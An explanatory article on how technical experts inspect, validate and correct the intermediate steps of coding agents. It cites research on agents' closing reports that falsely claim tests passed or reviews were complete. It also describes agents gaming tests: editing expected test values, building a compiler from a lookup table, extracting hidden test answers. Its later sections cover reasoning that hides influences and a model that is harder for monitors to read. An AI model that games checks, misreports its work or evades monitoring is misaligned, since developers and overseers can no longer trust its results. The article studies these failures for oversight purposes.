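# How Technical Experts Understand, Validate and Correct the Intermediate Steps of a Coding Agent's Work

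## What a coding agent produces between the request and the finished code

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read and edit files and run commands, and reacting to the results until it stops. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples. Earlier programming assistants suggested the next line or function, which the programmer accepted or ignored. An agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and works through it alone, often over dozens of steps. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, counted 456,535 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse) from five such agents on the code-hosting site GitHub by June 2025.

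Each run of a coding agent produces a trajectory, which is the full ordered record of the prompts, the model's stated reasoning, the tool calls, the tools' outputs and the edits. An intermediate step is any recorded decision or action between the request and the final output. A person with technical knowledge can read, test and change these steps, even though the model that produced them remains opaque. How useful this is depends on what the record contains and on who or what produced its contents.

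### The agent loop

Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, a paper on a debugger for coding agents, divide an agent into three parts. The language model produces text. The tools act on the code: they search it, edit it or run its tests. Between the two sits the agent program, which engineers also call a scaffold or a harness. It is ordinary software that sends the model its prompts and carries out the tool calls the model asks for. One cycle has four steps:

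1. The agent program sends the model a prompt with the user's request, standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the history of the run so far.
2. The model answers, usually with some reasoning and then a request to call a tool with particular arguments.
3. The agent program runs the tool.
4. The tool returns its output, and the agent program adds it to the history for the next prompt.

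The cycle repeats until the model responds without calling a tool. That final response is the closing report, which the user finds on returning.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a teaching agent whose entire loop takes 18 lines of code. Ark instructs the model to answer in three fields, "Thought", "Action" and "Action Input", and not to add a fourth called "Observation", which is reserved for the tool's real output. Models sometimes add one anyway, so Ark checks every answer and asks for a correction when needed. This protects people who later read the record from mistaking output the model invented for a real tool result.

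The model retains nothing from one call to the next. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that Codex therefore resends the conversation each time, and that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the prompt nears the limit of what the model can process at once, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version, and the model works from that version afterward.

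Nothing in the loop establishes that the task is done. The run ends when the model stops calling tools or, as the programmer Simon Willison put it in 2025, when it reaches a loosely defined "done" state. Valente gave Ark ten small tasks. On two of them, its work passed every visible test (the tests an agent can run while it works) but failed on the held-out tests (which the examiner keeps back to judge the result). In one, the agent had renamed a function and left another module depending on the old name.

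### What each artifact is evidence of

An artifact is something a step leaves behind that a person can examine separately. The artifacts of a run differ a good deal in what they can prove, mostly because of their different origins.

| Artifact | Origin | Evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model | What the model wrote that it would do |
| Stated reasoning | The model | The explanation the model gave before it acted |
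| Commands and other tool calls | The agent program's log | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Tool outputs | The tools | What came back at that moment |
| Successive diffs (line-by-line listings of changes) | Comparison of file versions | Exactly which lines changed at each step |
| Test results | The test runner | That one version of the code met one version of the tests |
| Closing report | The model | What the model wrote that it had done |

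Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) make the same distinction in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. The plan and the report are narration, while the agent program, not the model, writes the log as the calls happen. The log therefore records events, whereas the plan, the reasoning and the report are claims that may be true but need other evidence to support them.

Plans are weak evidence of what happens afterward. In 2,646 real sessions that had both a plan and a log, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. How far an agent strayed from its plan had no relation to whether the developer later changed its code. A reader who treats every departure from the plan as a warning will therefore investigate many harmless ones.

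Stated reasoning, the text in which a model sets out its thinking before it acts, often reaches the reader incomplete. In Bolin's sample record, the reasoning entry has a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt but the user cannot. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging, and a little over 6,600 contain reasoning traces. There is also dispute over whether the visible part is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the action.

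The log is the most reliable part of the record, but it is only as complete as the agent program makes it. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 agent programs and found that Aider overwrites older messages with a summary, while OpenHands keeps every event unaltered and shortens only the view it sends to the model. A genuine output in the log can also be partial. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent's command filtered a code checker's output down to the lines containing "Checked". The log accurately recorded everything that happened, including the filter, but the filtered output was only a line giving the number of files checked and the words "No fixes applied". The agent reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error.

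A diff shows exactly what changed, but not whether the change should have been made. The final diff is easy to get, but the successive ones often aren't because, as Hutter and Pradel point out, an agent typically works on its own copy of the code and hands over only the end state. Some agent programs do record the intermediate states. For example, Cline, also in Rombaut's sample, saves a snapshot of the files after every tool call.

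The closing report is the part many developers read, and it has the worst record. Yang and colleagues compared a sample of 435 reports from the SWE-chat sessions with the trajectories behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports referred, on average, to about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since the typical session ran to 59 actions and a summary of them all would be too long. Individual cases are harder to excuse. One report contained the sentence "All tests pass" although the agent had run no tests, only text searches through the test files.

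Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, which tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the final response either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. These were long reading tasks, where an agent has more reason to skip files and can easily hide it, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary bug fixes. The lowest rate of misleading responses among the twelve models was 59%, which makes the problem hard to attribute to one vendor or one weak model.

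Some statements in an agent's report deserve more doubt than others, though. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, compares final reports with recorded actions. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The counts are small, but the difference is in the expected direction, and an agent's admission that something is unfinished seems much safer to believe than a claim of success.

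### An invented run

The following invented run shows the artifacts side by side. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a shop's daily sales report, which leaves out orders from the last hour of the day.

1. The agent searches the code and opens the function that selects a day's orders. The function keeps orders from midnight up to, but not including, 23 hours later.
2. It rewrites the condition to keep orders up to and including 24 hours later.
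3. It runs the tests. One fails: the test expected 3 orders and got 4.
4. It opens the test file, writes "The expected count is out of date, because the report now includes the last hour", and changes the 3 to a 4.
5. It runs the tests again, and all of them pass.
6. It reports: "Fixed. The daily report now includes orders from the last hour. All tests pass."

The final diff comes down to this:

```diff
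-    return [o for o in orders if start <= o.time < start + hours(23)]
+    return [o for o in orders if start <= o.time <= start + hours(24)]

-    assert len(selected) == 3
+    assert len(selected) == 4
```

The test used four sample orders, at 09:15, 17:40, 22:30 and exactly midnight at the end of the day. None of them falls in the missing hour. The extra order is the midnight one, which was counted because the agent wrote "up to and including". That order belongs to the next day, so the old test was right. The shop will now count any order stamped exactly midnight twice, once in each day's report. This is a silent defect, an error in code that passes every check anyone has run.

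Someone who reads only the closing report learns that the last hour is back and that the tests pass. Both statements are true, so checking them against the facts would reveal no error. The problem is that the report doesn't mention the changed test.

Someone who reads the final diff sees both edits, and a careful reader might question the `<=`. The changed count looks harmless, because a report that used to drop orders now includes more of them. The diff doesn't show that the agent changed the count in response to a failing test. It may not show the sample orders either, since a diff normally prints only a few lines around each change.

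The trajectory includes the failure, its message, the agent's explanation and the contents of the test file, which refute the explanation. But readers have to notice the contradiction themselves. Nothing in the record marks step 4 as wrong, and a person who skims it will find a plausible sentence followed by a row of passing tests. Readers also can't tell from this record whether the model made an honest mistake or was gaming the test, as agents sometimes do.

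An edited test is not in itself a sign of cheating. In the experiments of *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. A narrower screen found no markers that make the test runner skip a test, and no runs where the agent's version passed but the project's original tests failed. The second check would have caught the invented run, because the original test, with its 3 restored, fails against the new code.

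### Behaviour, trajectory and activations

The three readers above could all see something written down. A person who can see only the program's behaviour has less to go on. They can run the sales report and look at the numbers, but the result is a black-box output, which they can judge only by what it does. Yesterday's late orders appear, so the fix looks good to them. To notice the double count, they would need reports for two neighbouring days and an order placed at exactly midnight between them.

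The second kind of access is to the trajectory, and most of what developers can do with an agent's steps depends on it. The third is to the model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. The makers of closed models rarely give outsiders this access.

The literature has names for these levels of access, but papers define them differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs, prompts and tool-call traces but not the model's weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to the model's internals, including activations, and an evaluator who can read the model's stated reasoning may still count as "black-box". It is safer to state what the person has access to than to rely on these labels.

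A trajectory shows what went into the model and what came out at every cycle, which is far more detail than the finished code gives. It does not show the computation that produced each output. In the invented run, a reader can establish that the explanation in step 4 is wrong, but not what led the model to write it. The cause matters much less to someone repairing the defect, which is in fully readable code, than to someone who wants to predict what the agent will do next time.

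### Understanding, validating and fixing a step

Understanding a step means being able to say what it did and why it matters. Step 4 changed a 3 to a 4. This matters because the number was the run's only check of the boundary between two days, and the agent changed it to fit the code.

Validating a step means getting evidence that it is right from a check that could have shown it was wrong. Rereading the agent's explanation doesn't count, because the explanation is part of what needs checking. Listing the orders that the new function selects from the sample would count, and so would placing one order at midnight and running the report for both days.

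Fixing a step means changing it so that the rest of the work comes out right. Here, `<=` in step 2 has to become `<`, so that the original test passes unchanged. Restoring the 3 without correcting step 2 would make the test fail again.

A case from Yang and colleagues shows that a person can manage one of understanding, validating and correcting an agent's work without the others. An agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The merge and the tests were sound, but the user could see that something was wrong because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy. Its first attempt at a repair pushed to the expected branch name and changed nothing. The agent then found the mistaken destination and pushed the same commit to the contributor's copy,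 which fixed the pull request. A final check of which commit the pull request pointed to confirmed the fix.

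## What the intermediate steps reveal that the finished code does not

Two runs can finish with the same test results even though one agent solved the task and the other only fitted its code to the tests. In the invented run, an agent that wrote `<` instead of `<=` would also have passed every test. Someone comparing the two runs by their test results would rate them equally, although only one would give the shop correct sales reports.

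A developer who has the finished code can read it as well as run its tests, and a good deal of bad work is visible in the code. Reading the agent's steps is worth the extra time when it reveals something that neither the test results nor the code would.

The distinction between judging outcomes and judging steps is older than coding agents. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLens* that Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2024) had already argued that signals about a model's intermediate reasoning differ from a verdict on its final answer.

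Sahoo and colleagues applied the distinction to 1,136 coding runs that had all passed their tests. Their software labels each action as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping, then compares the sequence with other successful runs on the same task. It classed 10.7% of the runs as "lucky" passes, in which the agent repeated failed attempts, broke things it had already fixed, skipped verification or worked in a confused order. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The "lucky" label describes how the agent worked, so a run with that label can still produce a correct fix. However, *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) points out that a patch can pass permissive tests and still miss what the developer wanted.

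### Fitting the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far success on visible tests overstates the quality of an agent's work. Its 30 systems-level tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The held-out tests combine those features. For an SQL database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might need all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and for every task a reference program passes both sets of tests.

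The measure is a subtraction:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving the goal it is meant to measure.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the held-out results varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies in the study. Weaker models generally had larger gaps. The gap at the 90th percentile also grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

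The most extreme result came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex was working under AIDE, a search program that generates many candidate versions and builds on those that score best on the visible tests. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line hash table. Its "compiler" looked up each program it received in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

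A developer could reject this compiler without seeing the trajectory, because it scores zero on the held-out tests and its code has a lookup table where the parser should be. But the trajectory also contains an earlier candidate, a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE passed it over because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests. A developer who had only the final version might start again, believing that the agent couldn't write a compiler. With the trajectory, they could continue from the earlier candidate.

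Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never built the shared parts that would let the features work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had introduced. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate, so "reward hacking gap" is a somewhat misleading name for what they measured. The gap includes both memorised answers and incomplete engineering, and they had to inspect the generated programs to tell the two apart.

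Giving the agent more tests had mixed results as a remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler.

### A library that the demo didn't use

The held-out tests in SpecBench detected the failures, but *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) found runs with perfect or near-perfect scores in which the agent hadn't delivered what the task required.

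Ma and colleagues asked GitHub's Copilot CLI, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI in a different web framework. The result had to be a reusable library, and the original's source code served as the specification. They wrote 222 browser tests to compare the new table's behaviour with the original's. Browser tests need a page to interact with, so these ran against a small demo application that was supposed to use the library.

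Each model attempted the task nine times. In three attempts, it had no access to the tests. In the other six, it could run them with a command that returned only their names and results. In three of those six, the instructions described the command as "a development aid, not as the goal".

Agents without the command built real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. Eleven of the twelve runs with the command passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. Ma and colleagues audited four features: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the demo contained its own working version of at least one of these features, while the library's version was unused or missing.

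They confirmed this by replacing the library's code for a feature with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

Nothing in the agents' closing reports indicated the problem. One GPT-5.5 report listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among the parts the agent had added. The files existed, but the demo used none of them. Another listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing", but the agent had delivered only a single 1,758-line file with no library in it. Both reports also gave 222 passing tests, which differed from the researchers' own count by at most one.

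A developer could establish all of this from the delivered code and the report, but would need the trajectory to see how it came about. The log of one Claude run records the agent running the tests 114 times. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent could check its work but lacked the habit of choosing, unprompted, a check suited to what it was building. The number can't support much more than that. In the six Claude runs with access to the command, the agents used it between 35 and 114 times, and in four of those runs the demo used the library for all four features.

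Developers can also learn from the agents' written intentions, but they need to check them against the code. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote early on that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four features. But a Claude agent that planned to "make sure every story matches the test names exactly" produced a library with all four in use. Either statement would give a developer good reason to inspect the library, but in the second case the developer would find nothing wrong with those features.

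The clearest example of information missing from the finished code comes from a Claude run without the command. The agent considered testing its table in a headless browser (one that runs without a window), then decided its unit tests were enough. The library failed 33 of the 222 browser tests. The finished code contains the unit tests, but only the record shows that the agent considered browser testing, the better check, and decided against it.

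The study covers 18 runs on one task, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

### Whether the agent ran its own program

A reader can't tell from a program's code whether the agent that wrote it ever ran it. The agent might mention a run in its closing report, but the reader can confirm it only by checking the log of commands.

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026), six models each tried 15 times to build the same task-management service. The agent program logged every command, so Canedo could count the attempts in which the agent ran its demo at least once.

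| Model | Attempts in which the agent ran its demo |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% (15 of 15) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% (12 of 15) |
| GPT-5 | 53% (8 of 15) |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% (6 of 15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% (0 of 15) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran its demo, but its code sometimes looked finished. When the specification was written as TypeScript interfaces, which define the functions and data types the code must provide, the model's code had handlers for all 25 required web addresses and scored 100% on an automated architecture check. That check examines the code's structure but doesn't establish that the service works. A developer couldn't tell from the score and the code that the agent had never tried the service.

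Canedo also proposes the rate as an indicator of a model's capability, because it falls steadily from the strongest model to the weakest. The fall is steady partly because the models are sorted by the rate itself. A judge model gave Haiku's work an average score of 6.55 out of 10, lower than GPT-5's (7.08) and GPT-5-mini's (6.68), although Haiku ran its demo more often than either. Six models are also too few for a general rule, and all of them are now some way behind the best.

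Running a demo is also a weak check, since an agent can run a program and overlook problems in the output. Canedo's more modest advice seems sound: if an agent hasn't run its own tests, nobody should trust the code without checking it some other way.

### A score that depends on how the model passed

Evaluators of AI models face the same problem on a larger scale. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

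GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent program. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts:

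| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is identical in all three rows.

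METR can apply its standard rule only after working out which passes involved cheating, and a pass mark doesn't show that. Any cheating it missed would count as a success, so even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR examined the way the model passed. For this evaluation, METR had access to the model's raw stated reasoning, which ordinary users can't see. It also warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might just be better at avoiding detection.

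OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Where reading the steps adds little

Held-out tests catch some of these failures without anyone reading a trajectory. SpecBench, for example, calculates its gap by running two sets of tests and subtracting one score from the other.

Such tests have to stay hidden from the agent, but GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about some of METR's. They also have to check the right thing. None of the 222 table tests checked whether the demo used the library, so code with no library at all could have passed every test.

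Reading the steps doesn't necessarily reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler had passed an established suite of more than 900 C programs, but on SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of that gap came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The established suite checks that valid programs work but not that a compiler rejects invalid ones. Someone reading a trajectory full of legitimate passes against that suite would have little reason for suspicion, and designing a test that exposes the omission is a separate skill.

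A clean trajectory can also end in wrong code when the agent misunderstands the request. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, point out that an agent may write both its code and its tests from the same misreading, so that the two agree but are both wrong. Suppose the agent in the sales example had assumed from the start that a midnight order belongs to both days, and written a new test to match. It would have had no failing test to explain away and no old number to change, so the record would look orderly. A reader could find the error only by knowing the shop's rule.

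Even correct code can come with weak tests. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three services to see which tests would detect them. A second agent, working in a fresh context, wrote tests that detected more of the faults than the original agent's tests did. The second agent's tests occasionally specified the wrong result, so they needed checking too.

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much reading the steps adds to information that is easier to get, using language models as the judges. Their agents wrote regression tests, which should fail while a bug is present and pass once it is gone. Before a bug is fixed, a developer can see only the failure. The researchers had the real fixes but withheld them from both the agents and the judges. Of 722 tests that ran and failed as hoped, only 208 (28.8%) were good by the researchers' standard, which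 also required a test to keep failing after an unrelated change.

The judge models read 1,255 trajectories and scored the quality of the work. Yan and colleagues tested whether those scores improved predictions that already used the visible result and the cost of the run. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen good result above a randomly chosen bad one. Scores from the four smaller judges produced no improvement distinguishable from zero. Scores from the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, raised AUC by 0.050. That gain fell to 0.020 when the predictions also used eight simple counts from the log, such as the number of files read and tests run.

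Yan and colleagues also told the largest judge how the visible check had turned out, and its scores became much better at separating good work from bad, improving by 0.103 on the same scale. The gain came from knowing the outcome, not from a better reading of the steps. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a systematic bias in judges that see a full run, and suggests that such scores often reflect whether a step looks relevant to the task rather than whether it contributed to the result.

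These experiments tested automated judges, and the judges in Yan and colleagues' study were fairly small. An expert may be able to run the code, question a step and look up the shop's rule about midnight, which those judges couldn't do.

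## How far the agent's stated reasoning can be relied on

In the invented run, the sample orders show that the agent's stated reason for changing the test's expected count from 3 to 4 was wrong. They can't show whether the agent really made the edit for that reason, because an honest mistake and an attempt to game the test would leave the same record.

Researchers test a model's stated reasoning by running the model twice and changing one thing between the runs. If the answer changes, they know one real cause of it and can check whether the stated reasoning mentions that cause.

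### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question with four options. The experimenter asks again, adding that a Stanford chemistry professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model switches to C and its reasoning mentions the professor, the experimenter classes the reasoning as faithful. If the reasoning gives a chemical argument for C without mentioning the professor, the experimenter classes it as unfaithful, because the remark about the professor was the only thing that changed. If the model stays with B, the experimenter excludes the run, because the hint had no effect to acknowledge.

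faithfulness rate = answers that followed the hint and acknowledged it ÷ all answers that followed the hint

The hint-based test design comes from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, whose *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the usual starting point for this debate. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard tests of knowledge. According to Young's account of their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length isn't evidence of candour. When reward-based training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

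Young's own figures, from models released up to early 2026, are higher. Of 10,276 answers that followed a hint, 69.7% came with reasoning that acknowledged it. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. It also varied with the kind of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
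| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The grader hint is closest to a coding agent's situation, because an agent can often see what result the tests expect. Even for this hint, the stated reasoning left it out in more than a fifth of the cases where the hint had changed the answer.

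These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Those in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% overall. For the expert's opinion, it gave 97.3%, compared with Claude's 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% in the Anthropic study to 74.8% in Young's doesn't prove progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Under either method, models sometimes leave out a real cause of their answer, and some do so often.

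Young searched the models' reasoning and final answers for words referring to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young infers that models suppress what they have recognised. But the final answers may also omit the hint because answers to multiple-choice questions are short and nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them. In either case, a person who reads only the final message misses most of the acknowledgments.

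*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a variant that plants the hint in the model's reasoning. The researchers insert a thought, for example that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. They then check whether the output omits him and whether the model discloses why. The paper reports that the inserted thoughts influence the output but the models don't disclose that influence.

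A developer could try something similar on the sales report. They would restore the run to the moment before the agent edited the test, tell the agent that nobody will run that test again, and repeat this many times, because a model's output varies. If the agent then usually left the 3 unchanged, the failing test probably caused the original edit. Young ran each condition only once, so some answers that seemed to follow a hint may have changed for other reasons. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, run each case 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and measure the effect as the difference between the two rates. Few developers would do those 60 runs to explain one changed number.

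### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

A reader can catch a bad edit even if the agent's stated reasoning is not completely faithful to the model's computation. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict or detect a property of the model's behaviour from its stated reasoning and actions. Guan and colleagues use long multiplication to explain how this differs from faithfulness. A model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 may leave that step out, which makes its stated reasoning an incomplete account of the computation, but a reader who also knows the step can still follow the reasoning. Guan and colleagues consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure.

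Reasoning is hard to monitor when it omits relevant information or when the reader can't understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes using a language model to score existing reasoning for coverage and legibility. The scores describe a model's default behaviour and don't account for a model that strategically adapts its reasoning. The paper also advises against training models on the scores, since a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

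*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed explanation of why a model's stated reasoning should contain useful information. It is a position paper whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. Its main argument is that models use the text as working memory. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text.

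Models need to reason in writing on hard tasks, and they often do it on easier ones too. Korbak and colleagues note, for example, that models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, but they consider this tendency to write out reasoning less dependable than the need to do so on hard tasks, because training could remove it.

The argument for monitoring an agent's written reasoning is weakest when the harmful step is small. An agent may need pages of reasoning to trace a fault through ten files, but hardly any to change a 3 to a 4. Korbak and colleagues concede that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but can't by itself provide strong evidence of safety. Developers therefore have good reason to inspect an edit when the agent mentions taking a shortcut, but little reason to skip the inspection just because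 it doesn't mention one.

They also warned that monitorability might not last. Training that rewards only correct results could let the reasoning drift from readable English. Training that rewards the reasoning for looking good could produce acceptable text without changing the behaviour behind it. New architectures might also let models do long calculations without writing anything. They asked AI companies to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

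### Measurements before and after GPT-6 Astra

The first large set of measurements from OpenAI was encouraging. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations in which one model, the monitor, reads a record of another model's work and tries to infer something about that model. Depending on the evaluation, the monitor has to identify which change in the environment altered the model's behaviour, name the solution method the model used, or predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

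OpenAI also tried questioning models afterward, for example by asking "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped most when the monitor could read the new reasoning the question prompted. The replies alone helped less, which fits developers' reports that agents give confident but wrong explanations of their actions.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had little ability to control what appeared in their reasoning, and took this as a reason to trust reasoning monitors more. It cautioned that it didn't know whether this would last. But six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This control still weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

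OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial".

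OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This fall is harder to interpret when the model has also become harder to monitor, but OpenAI bases its claim about alignment on other evaluations too. It describes alignment as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional one, and concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the model's reasoning.

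In a result that bears directly on the working-memory argument, the UK institute estimated that Astra has a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics problems when it writes no reasoning, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have been trained on some of the problems, which would inflate the figure. If the estimate is roughly right, far fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning. The institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but it was more compressed than before and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. The institute didn't test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

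Astra's design has raised a further concern. According to Fortune (2026), it uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine they mainly feared the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had named new architectures as a threat a year earlier.

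### What providers return to developers

Most of these experiments used raw reasoning, which developers working with closed models rarely get. Anthropic says in its documentation that the text in a thinking block is a summary of Claude's reasoning and "never the raw chain of thought". A setting controls whether the summary appears, and many models omit it by default, though developers pay for the reasoning either way.

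| Model or product | Reasoning the developer receives |
|---|---|
| Open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 | Full text |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full text |
| Claude 4 models | A summary |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing by default, a summary on request |
| Codex, in Bolin's sample record | A short summary and an encrypted block |

The entry for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, confirms that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full reasoning. It also says that customers who want the full reasoning from Claude 4 models should contact their account team, and that a separate model writes the summaries.

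Even the summaries can be missing. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of them failed to arrive on long simulated cyber runs, which the institute says could undermine monitoring that relies on summaries. Developers could have the same problem on long coding runs, although the institute's figure comes only from its own tests.

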